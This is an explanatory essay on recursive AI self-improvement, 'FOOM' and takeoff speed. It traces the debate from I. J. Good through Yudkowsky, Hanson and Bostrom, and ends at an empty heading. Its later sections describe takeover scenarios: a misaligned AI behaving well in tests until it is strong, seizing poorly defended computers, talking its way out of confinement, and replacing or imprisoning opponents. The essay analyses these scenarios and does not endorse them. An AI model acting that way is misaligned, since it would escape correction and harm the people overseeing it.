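# Rapid AI self-improvement ("FOOM"), the fear of sudden loss of control, and the money invested in AI

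## What rapid self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each generation of AI systems does the work of improving the next. If each generation does that work better than the last, progress could speed up without any extra effort from people. Some researchers think self-improvement could raise AI capabilities far faster than human-led research could, which they call an intelligence explosion. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. "FOOM" is the informal name for its most sudden version, in which one AI system or project goes from modest to overwhelming ability in days to months. Takeoff speed is the more general term for how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it.

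People worry that a fast takeoff could lead to loss of control, meaning that they could no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their wishes. The companies trying to automate AI research are also signing very large contracts for chips and data centres, but these contracts don't necessarily show that the companies expect an intelligence explosion.

### How developers build a large model

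A large AI model is a neural network, a huge collection of adjustable numbers (the "weights") that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers produce the weights through training rather than writing them by hand. Developers first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run this data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the result, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check, such as working code. Running the finished model for users takes more chips.

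Compute is the computing capacity used to train models, run experiments and run finished models. Models improve with more compute, more data and better methods. Algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability, has increased a lot. For example, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that by 2026 better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700.

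*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 report for Google DeepMind by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, estimates that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of roughly 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Each factor is uncertain, and the product is more uncertain still. The breakdown nevertheless suggests that an explosion would most plausibly start with algorithms. Better chips need factories and more chips need money, but a better algorithm is only software, and a clever enough AI could in principle find one within hours.

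Finding an idea that works takes experiments. Researchers try many ideas on smaller models before they commit to a big training run, and most fail. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, while the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

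*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It divides AI researchers' work along the lines of two common job titles. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs, assemble datasets and make things run faster. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve scarce compute. The report also ranks the work by difficulty, from engineering, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to setting the direction of a whole research programme. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, so forecasters may get evidence about the hardest tasks only shortly before AI can do all of them.

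### Three processes with one name

People use "recursive self-improvement" for at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion follows.

In its loosest sense, recursive self-improvement covers AI that helps human researchers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, because of signs that AI was helping speed up AI research. OpenAI likewise wrote of "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in its systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. A stricter sense covers only AI that does the research unaided. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from mid-2026, reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds "We are not there yet". Because the definitions differ, OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements can both be right.

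Economists care more about self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs such as human researchers or chips don't grow. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to study this directly because they find that people use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. They point out that almost any technology in history would meet the loosest definition.

AI could help researchers without ever fully automating their work. Suppose that coding and running experiments take up 80% of a laboratory's time, and AI makes them instantaneous. The remaining 20% still takes as long as before, so the laboratory becomes at most five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Toner and colleagues describe another possibility, in which people keep discovering that progress needs some new contribution that AI cannot yet make. Research might then go very fast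 with humans still central to it.

Even full automation of AI research would not guarantee acceleration, because discoveries tend to get harder as a field matures. Whether progress accelerates depends on the return to research, usually written *r*, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. In the simplest case, doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If *r* is 2, doubling the research effort doubles efficiency twice, which allows a larger increase in effort in the next round. If *r* is 0.5, doubling the effort raises efficiency by only 41%, the resulting 41% increase in effort raises it by another 19%, and the gains keep shrinking even though all the research is automated.

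Acceleration could also, in principle, begin while people still do part of the work, provided the feedback through the part AI does is strong enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly argues that the switch to self-amplifying progress depends on the strength of the feedback loop, not on AI reaching any particular level of intelligence.

Even self-sustaining acceleration may not last. If the code that runs a company's chips is 50% efficient, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this sort, in which AI rapidly exhausts the improvements it is good at finding and then has to wait for the others. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. For example, if capability doubled in twelve months, then in six, then in three, and so on, the intervals would add up to two years, at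 which point the formula gives infinity. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems, frictions normally bend such a curve into an S-shape long before then. This is a fair objection to the mathematical version, but growth that levelled off at a thousand times today's capability would still be an explosion in the ordinary sense.

### The argument in five assumptions

Stripped down, the case for expecting an explosion that escapes human control needs all of the following.

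1. AI can do AI research, including the parts that call for judgement.
2. Better AI does that research better.
3. The gains outrun the rising difficulty of new discoveries.
4. No other input, such as chips, data or people, holds the loop back.
5. The result comes faster than people can check and correct it.

Assumption 1 depends on whether AI can do the work on the upper rungs of the ladder. Anthropic reports that by mid-2026 Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but was still much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. The company doubts that this weakness will delay self-improvement for long. It argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas that change the whole approach come years apart. That is a plausible description of the last decade, but Anthropic sells AI that does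 research, so it has a commercial interest in this view. It also concedes that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce good research judgement.

Assumption 2 may not hold, because a new model can be much better at mathematics, or at some benchmark, and hardly better at picking experiments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that improving one component of a system does not necessarily improve the system's general research ability. A system that improves itself also needs a way to test whether a change was an improvement, and no good test exists for general abilities beyond the human level. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and think that self-improvement could stall or degenerate without a solution.

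The best-known evidence against assumption 3 comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that 18 times as many artificial researchers would not be hard to supply, because a company could get them within hours by shifting chips from other work, or in a little over a year by waiting for effective compute to grow by that much. This reply works for the thinking part of research but, as they acknowledge, doesn't cover the experiments.

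Assumption 4 matters here. A digital researcher running at superhuman speed still has to wait for its training runs to finish, and it cannot speed up a chip factory much. Some algorithmic improvements may pay off only in very large models, in which case better ideas would go unused until enough compute was available. High-quality data could also run short. Whether these limits would stop progress or only slow it is among the main disagreements in the field, and Toner and colleagues found it hard to settle with evidence. If no bottleneck has appeared so far, that may be because none exists or because AI has not reached it yet.

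Assumption 5 differs from the others because it concerns people and institutions as much as machines. Toner and colleagues argue that automation threatens oversight because researchers understand less of a process they no longer carry out and have less time to react to its results. But human review also slows the self-improvement loop, which counts against assumption 4. At Anthropic, for example, human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of it. Competition pushes companies to drop review, which maintains their speed and makes assumption 5 more likely to hold.

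Rapid self-improvement alone would not be enough to cause loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for it: AI systems able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The tendency usually comes from misalignment, meaning that a system's behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intend. A fast takeoff would leave less time to notice and fix misalignment, but would not by itself create it. People could also lose control slowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts passively ceding control to AI as loss of control, alongside cases where AI systems actively undermine it, and passive ceding can happen without an intelligence explosion.

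### Why a company might spend ahead of demand

Revenue is what a company earns from its customers. Capital expenditure is money it spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. A compute commitment is a contract to pay for computing capacity over several years, and the buyer often owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Adding capital expenditure to compute commitments may count some computing capacity twice, because a cloud company that builds a data centre records capital expenditure, while the AI company that promises to rent it takes on a compute commitment.

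AI companies have ordinary reasons to commit to far more compute than their present customers need. Data centres take time to build, and AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If that growth continues and a data centre takes two years to build, a company has to order enough compute for nine times today's sales. If growth stops, it will have spent heavily on capacity its customers don't need. Research and development also accounts for most of AI companies' compute spending, so many of the chips are not meant for serving customers.

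Investors make this possible. Cunningham and colleagues observe that AI laboratories' budgets depend largely on what investors expect and only partly on current revenue. Better models attract more investment, which buys more compute, which makes better models. This is also a feedback loop, and it can run without any AI doing research. It could loosen the limits behind assumption 4 for as long as investors keep paying. A company might therefore sign the same contract whether it expects an intelligence explosion or many more subscribers.

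As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at Anthropic and runs many of its experiments, while people still set most of the research directions. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research was getting stronger but not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself.

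## The original argument for an explosion, 1965 to 2008

The classic statement of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design even better ones. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything again.

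A timeline of early writing in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) shows that parts of this idea are older. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1949 that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones, so the process may become "explosive". Alan Turing, with whom Good had worked on early computers, wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. By 1959 Good had combined the two ideas, reasoning that once a machine is good enough at design, people can have it design its own successor.

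### Good's argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument has five steps.

1. People build a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design a better machine than any person could.
4. People designed the first machine, so it can design one better than itself.
5. Each new machine can do the same, and machine intelligence explodes.

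Good gave little argument for the first step in the famous passage, but he had tried to supply one in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He supposed that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would then buy the latent intelligence of a baby, and a small percentage more would buy that of the baby Newton. People would educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By "explosive" Good meant only that science would advance far faster than it ever had, a much weaker claim than infinite growth.

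Good's guess was that this would happen in 1978. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that there was none. The book's editor added a note that some problems might take even a very good artificial intelligence a very long time to solve. The editor's example was psychical research, but the objection applies equally to AI research.

Good left the fourth step unstated. The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied it in *The Singularity* (2010), reasoning that a machine better than people at designing machines must be able to improve on whatever people designed, including itself. This argument is loose because Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, while a large organisation would probably have built it. A machine that beats every individual researcher may not beat ten thousand of them working together. Many copies of the machine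 might, but then the explosion depends on having enough computers to run them, as well as on intelligence.

Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make only if it was "docile" enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People often leave out this condition when they quote him. Chalmers' quotation stops just before it, though *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, includes it. The condition is hard to meet, because people could trust the machine's advice about controlling it only if it already had the aim of helping them. Good had recognised this problem in 1959, when he wrote that the important thing would be to give such machines "the aim of serving human beings". He still favoured building one, and his 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early.

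### How much better, and how soon?

Even if all five steps are right and every machine can design a better one, the argument doesn't establish how much better the next machine will be or how long it will take to design.

Every machine can improve on its designer, as Good's argument requires, without producing an explosion in any useful sense. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more capable, which designs one 5% more capable, which designs one 2.5% more capable, and so on. No machine in the series is ever more than about 21% more capable than the first. Or suppose every generation gains the full 10% but takes twice as long to design as the one before. If the first redesign takes a year, ten of them take 1,023 years and raise capability by a factor of only 2.6.

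To predict an explosion, the argument needs a further assumption about returns, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers thought denying this thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the whole argument, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 authors who replied to his paper concentrated on it. The philosopher Thorstad argued in 2024 that advocates had given too little support for the growth they assumed.

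Chalmers argued that AI beyond the most intelligent human will lead "soon after" to AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He defined "soon after" as within decades, though he added that "within years" would not be unreasonable. Someone could accept that conclusion and still expect people to have plenty of time to react.

One early argument that progress would be fast relied on faster chips. If computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are programs running on those chips, then the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published a version of this argument in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, gave a short one in 1996. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and considers it logically separate from Good's, since machines could get faster without getting more intelligent,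 and vice versa. The two would work well together, but physical limits would eventually stop both.

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge instead used an analogy, predicting a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can try things out in their heads, which is far faster. Vinge argued that minds greater than ours would speed things up again and would create still more intelligent minds even faster. The analogy makes a large jump in speed easier to imagine, but it rests on one earlier jump and gives no reason to expect the next to take a week rather than a century.

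The early forecasts of timing were not very good. Chalmers records that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and that Yudkowsky, in 1996, expected a singularity by 2021. Vinge expected one by 2030. The two missed dates cast more doubt on the forecasters' sense of timing than on the mechanism, since an explosion could start late and still be fast.

### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden explosion

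Yudkowsky then helped found the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long proposal for an AI whose goals would stay benevolent as it rewrote itself. He made his fullest case that AI self-improvement would be sudden in a series of blog posts in late 2008, during an argument with the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that a single project would get so far ahead of the others. The institute later collected the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

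"Foom" is a sound effect, like "boom". Yudkowsky used it in 2008 to describe an AI that becomes vastly smarter than anything else and can soon produce technology that would have taken people decades. He expected this to take weeks or hours, rather than years or decades, and to happen in one place.

Yudkowsky's main reason was that an AI could rewrite the way it thinks, which people have never done. He separated the causes of progress into five layers. The bottom layer is whatever someone makes, such as a bridge. The second is knowledge, such as the physics of loads, and the third is knowledge about how to get knowledge, such as the experimental method. The fourth is thinking itself, which in people means the brain's circuitry. The top layer is whatever produced that circuitry, which for people was natural selection.

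People have made huge improvements to the lower layers, and those improvements reinforce each other. Farming supported cities, cities supported specialists, and specialists invented better tools. But the brains that made these improvements have hardly changed in ten thousand years.

Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm, it can install the new one in itself and become better at writing algorithms. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting interest. A bond that pays $10 a year yields $30 after three years if the owner spends the interest, but the holding grows exponentially if the owner buys more bonds with it. In symbols, *y* = *mt* becomes d*y*/d*t* = *my*, whose solution is proportional to *e*^(*mt*).

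Some readers replied that humanity had long been improving itself. Computers already helped to design computers, for instance, and people thought better with books and machines. Yudkowsky answered that none of this had changed the brain itself, so past trends were a poor guide to what would happen once something did. A new feedback loop does give reason to distrust the old trend, but it doesn't by itself show that the new one will be explosive.

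Another reader doubted that an AI's mind would be in its code. The code would probably be short and already well optimised, this reader suggested, while the mind would be a vast collection of learned coefficients and connections that the AI could not easily understand. That describes today's neural networks well. A neural network can't improve its thinking much by editing a few lines of code. It has to find a better training method and then train a successor, which takes weeks or months on many chips. The feedback loop still exists, because a better AI researcher can still build a better AI, but each cycle is much slower than in Yudkowsky's picture of a program rewriting itself in memory.

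### A multiplication factor just above one

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses the story of the first nuclear reactor to explain why a loop like this could suddenly take off even if AI improves gradually. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite, under a Chicago sports ground in 1942.

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. Fermi had calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. With layer 57 in place, the team drew out a control rod a little at a time. At each stage the radiation rose and levelled off. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time it would not level off. With *k* at 1.0006, the intensity doubled every two minutes for 28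 minutes, a 16,000-fold increase, before Fermi shut the pile down.

At 0.9994, by contrast, every chain of splits eventually dies out. A difference of about a tenth of a percent therefore determines whether the reaction fades or keeps growing until somebody stops it. For AI, *k* would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Researchers might raise it slowly for years with little effect, then see improvements start to multiply once it passes 1.

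The comparison supports a threshold better than it supports a fast explosion. At a *k* of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations. Fermi's pile went through them in two minutes because each took about a tenth of a second. If a generation of AI research took six months, doubling the pace of improvement at the same *k* would take nearly 600 years. Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee a fast explosion, which also requires *k* to be well above 1 or the generations to be very short.

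Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact because neutrons do the same thing over and over, whereas an AI has to find a new improvement each time. A reader also pointed out that Fermi had a theory that predicted which layer would matter, and nobody had such a theory for AI.

Yudkowsky also thought that an AI might cross the threshold by getting more computers, just as adding uranium to a pile raises *k* without changing how any atom behaves. A slowly improving AI might break into poorly defended machines across the internet, or rent more. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times faster at improving itself, every later improvement would run on all the extra machines. He believed that hardware had advanced much further than AI theory, so the world was full of fast computers that nobody knew how to use for thinking.

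This looks less true now. Compute is already scarce in AI research, so an AI would find less spare capacity relative to what it was already using. A much better algorithm could restore that spare capacity, though. If a discovery cut the computing power AI needs by a factor of a thousand, the existing chips would suddenly be able to do the work of a thousand times as many.

### Fizzle or explosion

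Yudkowsky did not think that self-improvement always leads to an explosion. A compiler, which is a program that translates other programs into efficient machine code, can make itself run perhaps 50% faster by compiling itself, but only once. EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, could revise its own rules of thumb, including the rules for revising rules. It made some useful changes and then stopped making progress. Hall (2007) wrote in *Self-improving AI* that attempts to build a system that improves itself indefinitely had failed consistently for half a century, and that critics called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy".

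Yudkowsky thought these programs stalled because they were far too weak to find many improvements to themselves. He expected a strong enough AI to explode, and thought there was little middle ground between stalling and exploding, because small differences compound when a system's output feeds back into its ability to improve. Progress at a pace comfortable for people would require gains to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he likened to flying through a narrow keyhole.

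Yudkowsky's evidence that the gains would not run out came from evolution. Natural selection, which has no foresight, kept producing better brains without visibly slowing down. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Human intelligence also did not need an enormous brain, since ours is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. If natural selection met no barrier on the way to human intelligence, Yudkowsky saw little reason for an intelligent designer to meet one just beyond it.

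Improvements might, however, get harder to find when an AI is designing them. A blind process such as evolution finds improvements in any order, while a good designer makes the easy ones first and is left with the hard ones. Yudkowsky mentioned this possibility but considered it a small loophole. The record of human research suggests it is larger, since progress in computer chips has needed more and more researchers.

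The keyhole argument has its own difficulty, because the growth rate *m* in Yudkowsky's equation, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, can take any value, and 20% a year is no more special than 20% an hour. Yudkowsky accepted that he couldn't calculate the rate. When the commenter Phil Goetz asked how he could then rule out a slow takeoff, he answered that estimating the size of a keyhole is easier than predicting a path. He meant that human timescales are a tiny part of the range of possible speeds, so an AI's speed would probably fall outside them.

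This would be a good answer if the speed came at random from the whole range. Goetz replied that it doesn't, because people build the first such AI and it relies on a human economy for parts for some time afterwards, which would tie its early progress to human timescales. His objection seems stronger in 2026 than it did in 2008, because AI research now depends heavily on chips, power stations and long training runs. The objection doesn't rule out a later jump to a much higher speed, and Yudkowsky expected the real explosion only when AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers.

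### From speed to loss of control

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion could lead to utopia or to human extinction, depending on how the machines handled it. The argument that it would lead to loss of control goes roughly like this.

1. The AI's goals conflict with what people want.
2. It becomes far more capable before people have seen such systems fail and learned from the failures.
3. The safety methods that people rely on have passed tests only on weaker systems.
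4. The AI's lead is too large for rival developers or governments to check.
5. It uses that lead to prevent people from correcting it or switching it off.

A slower takeoff would give people time to learn from failures and test their methods on stronger systems, and would help rivals keep up. By itself, it would not improve the AI's goals, which make the AI resist correction.

The Singularity Institute argued that an AI's goals could conflict with people's even if the AI bore them no malice. People need scarce resources to survive, and an AI indifferent to people could use the same resources for other purposes. The argument applies equally to an AI that took a century to develop.

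How much people can learn from AI failures depends heavily on how fast AI improves. Engineers normally make complicated things safe by watching them fail and fixing them. If AI improves over years, one system's clumsy attempt to deceive its operators can warn them before a later system deceives them well. But if it improves over days, the first serious failure may come from a system that is already too capable to stop. Goetz observed that an AI has to become very good at many things before it can rewrite an AI textbook, which might give people years or decades of warning before an explosion. An AI that writes most of a company's code, as Claude does at Anthropic, is a warning of that kind, though people may not act on it.

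The reliability of a safety test depends largely on how much more capable the AI is in use than it was during the test, and a fast takeoff makes that gap large. But misaligned goals can spoil a test at any takeoff speed, because a weak system whose goals conflict with its makers' has a reason to behave well until it is strong. In *The Adolescence of P1*, a 1977 novel in Muehlhauser's timeline, a program fakes its own death and grows in secret.

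Whether one project gains an unmanageable lead depends almost entirely on how fast capability grows. If two projects are six months apart, the leader is only 19% ahead when capability doubles every two years, but ahead by a factor of 64 when it doubles every month. A lead that large would be dangerous even if the AI were perfectly obedient, because nobody could restrain the people who gave it orders. In 1962 Good wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations.

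An AI needs ability and a motive to resist correction, but not necessarily a fast takeoff. Vinge argued that confinement would fail against a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers, because it would have years of its own time to devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. His argument depends on how fast the AI thinks, not on how quickly people went from weak AI to strong. Good's example, from 1970, unfolds more slowly. The machine recommends that its operators be well-paid older men who don't worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots and has its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned. Good concluded that people must monitor the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians.

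## The dispute over how sudden it would be, 2008 to 2018

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, had suggested earlier that year that the world economy, then doubling about every fifteen years, might one day double in a week to a month. But he doubted that one small project would race ahead while everyone else stood still. If the whole economy speeds up, rivals of the leading project speed up too and may be able to restrain the leader.

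When the debate came out as a book, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2013) wrote that Hanson thought Yudkowsky's scenario quite unlikely, while Yudkowsky thought it reasonably likely provided that civilisation didn't collapse first. Both accepted that they might be wrong.

### Hanson's case for many small steps

Hanson and Yudkowsky began their debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

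Yudkowsky answered that the company would need something on the scale of the invention of animal brains, human brains or industry. He said he would distrust an UberTool company that talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in such a tool wouldn't act that way. The remark is more interesting now that companies trying to automate AI research raise money from ordinary investors.

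Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. The team was exceptionally skilled, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. But its tools never made it radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.

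Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have saved the project. He thought that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AI is like that, a secretive team with one brilliant idea would still have to trade for or copy thousands of lesser ones from other people, who could also copy its idea.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be wide when early wins make later wins easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows when competitors buy parts from each other, use the same standards or learn each other's secrets. He thought secrets had become much harder to keep over history. The first successful form of life seems to have wiped out every other kind, but farming and industry benefited many groups besides the ones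 that started them.

Near the end of the debate, Hanson estimated how fast an AI would have to improve in Yudkowsky's scenario. He guessed that an AI going from unimportant to able to take over the world in a week would have to increase its capability by more than 20 orders of magnitude. That is about 60 doublings, or one every 2.8 hours. He knew of nothing like it in the history of innovation.

### Yudkowsky's replies

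Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because his tools didn't improve the most important part of the process, the inventor's brain. A mouse saves some time, but by Amdahl's law even a perfect one couldn't make an inventor much faster, because the brain still does nearly all of the inventing. An AI that improved its own thinking would be improving the part that takes most of the time.

His main historical example was the human brain. Our ancestors' brains were not very different from those of other apes, and they improved by a process that had been running for hundreds of millions of years. Yet one species ended up controlling the planet. The other apes didn't get a share of the gains by trading with humans or by copying the design of the human brain.

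Hanson replied that this was because genes rarely cross between species, so chimpanzees had no way to acquire early humans' better brains. Inventions spread between people through imitation and conversation as well as conquest, which has limited how far ahead an inventor can get. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether advances would spread between rival AI projects, as they do between firms, or mostly stay within one project, as genes stay within a species.

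Yudkowsky thought AI systems would be more like species, at least in the contents of their minds. He pointed out that in 2008 nobody could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new AI system. A chess programmer could get a database of past games, but not another program's understanding of them. Hanson answered that systems able to share would beat systems that couldn't, so the field would probably settle on common standards.

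Neither prediction looks entirely right in 2026. It is still hard to insert what one neural network has learned into a network with a different design. But leading AI companies use broadly similar methods, hire each other's staff and can train a model on the outputs of a rival's, so much of what one company learns still reaches the others. This is closer to Hanson's world of firms. That might change if a company's AI did most of its research and the company kept the results secret.

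Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what makes a mind powerful. Douglas Lenat, whose program EURISKO had stalled, thought AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and Hanson had some sympathy for this view. Lenat's remedy was Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky expected a better design for learning to matter far more. He was right about Cyc, since modern language models learn from raw text. But they need an enormous amount of it, which suggests Hanson was right to care about content.

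### What would have changed their minds

According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson could change his view of intelligence if he saw examples of single, large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. He would pay particular attention to evidence that human brains differ from other primates' brains in some important architectural feature, because one design change may then have made a large difference. If humans succeeded mainly because they could learn from each other, their example gives much less support to the idea of a lone AI quickly getting far ahead.

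Yudkowsky also relied heavily on this episode but drew the opposite conclusion. In his view, natural selection had already shown that modest changes to a brain can have enormous effects.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. The question was whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry did. Hanson won over more of the audience, though he noted that contrarians usually do. He concluded in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that one team was quite unlikely to find an architectural innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to world-conquering in a few weeks.

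DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, introduced in 2017, was a possible example of a large innovation. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and within three days it was better than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before. Yudkowsky thought this showed how quickly a simple design could overtake centuries of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that Go is a single, well-defined task and that general intelligence might need very many tools as good as this one. Hanson's reply seems fair, because I. J. Good's argument concerns machines that can do everything, but AlphaGo Zero did make sudden progress in one field more believable.

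### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The comparisons with Engelbart, chimpanzees and farming had an obvious weakness, because each side could choose the one that suited it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to state the question in a form that evidence could settle. He asked about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a mind becomes at thinking when it uses its thinking to improve itself.

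If each round of redesign brings the same percentage gain, growth is exponential, but if the gains keep halving, growth levels off. Yudkowsky proposed that everyone in the dispute draw a curve of these gains and say which curves the historical record had already ruled out. He considered several possible sources of evidence, including human evolution and the improvement of chess programs.

The report's most original argument concerns brain size. A large brain uses a lot of energy and makes birth dangerous, so natural selection should enlarge it only while the benefit of a little more brain outweighs these drawbacks. If every extra bit of brain were worth less than the last, growth should have stopped early, but our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that the benefit of additional brain was rising, presumably because evolution was also finding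 better ways to wire it, much as better software can make extra hardware more valuable.

This argument is clever, but Hanson's explanation also fits the facts. Once people could learn from each other, they had more to learn, so a large brain would have become more useful even if its wiring had stayed the same. Easier access to calories, perhaps through cooking, would also have allowed bigger brains. Yudkowsky presented most of his questions as open, and economists made few attempts to estimate the curves until the 2020s.

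### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same question into a simple formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

*rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. It can come from the project's staff, the outside world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort each further unit of improvement takes. After the point Bostrom called the "crossover", most of the optimisation power comes from the system itself. He called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries.

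Suppose an AI starts at human-level capability, set at 1, and does all the research, so that its optimisation power equals its capability. If recalcitrance starts at 2, capability initially grows at a rate of 0.5 a year. Later growth depends on how recalcitrance changes as the AI improves.

| Recalcitrance as capability rises | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion (2 ÷ capability) | 1.8 years | 1.98 years |
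| Stays at 2 | 4.6 years | 9.2 years |
| Rises in proportion (2 × capability) | 18 years | 198 years |

In the top row, capability reaches infinity after exactly two years. In the bottom row, it grows by 0.5 every year forever, even though the AI keeps getting better at research. All three cases begin at the same speed, so somebody watching the first few weeks could hardly tell them apart.

The formula therefore organises the disagreement, but it can't predict anything without a figure for recalcitrance, and Bostrom had only informal reasons to expect a low one. He thought, for example, that an AI which had just learned to read well could quickly absorb the contents of the internet, and that a project might have a lot of spare hardware to move its AI onto. Developers now train models on internet text long before the models reach human level, so much of the first gain has already been used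 up. Each gain would also produce only a single jump, after which recalcitrance may rise again.

The shape of the curve also depends on how intelligence is measured, and there is no agreed scale. On a scale where each step is a doubling, the exponential growth in the middle row becomes a straight line.

### Thorstad's critique of the growth assumptions

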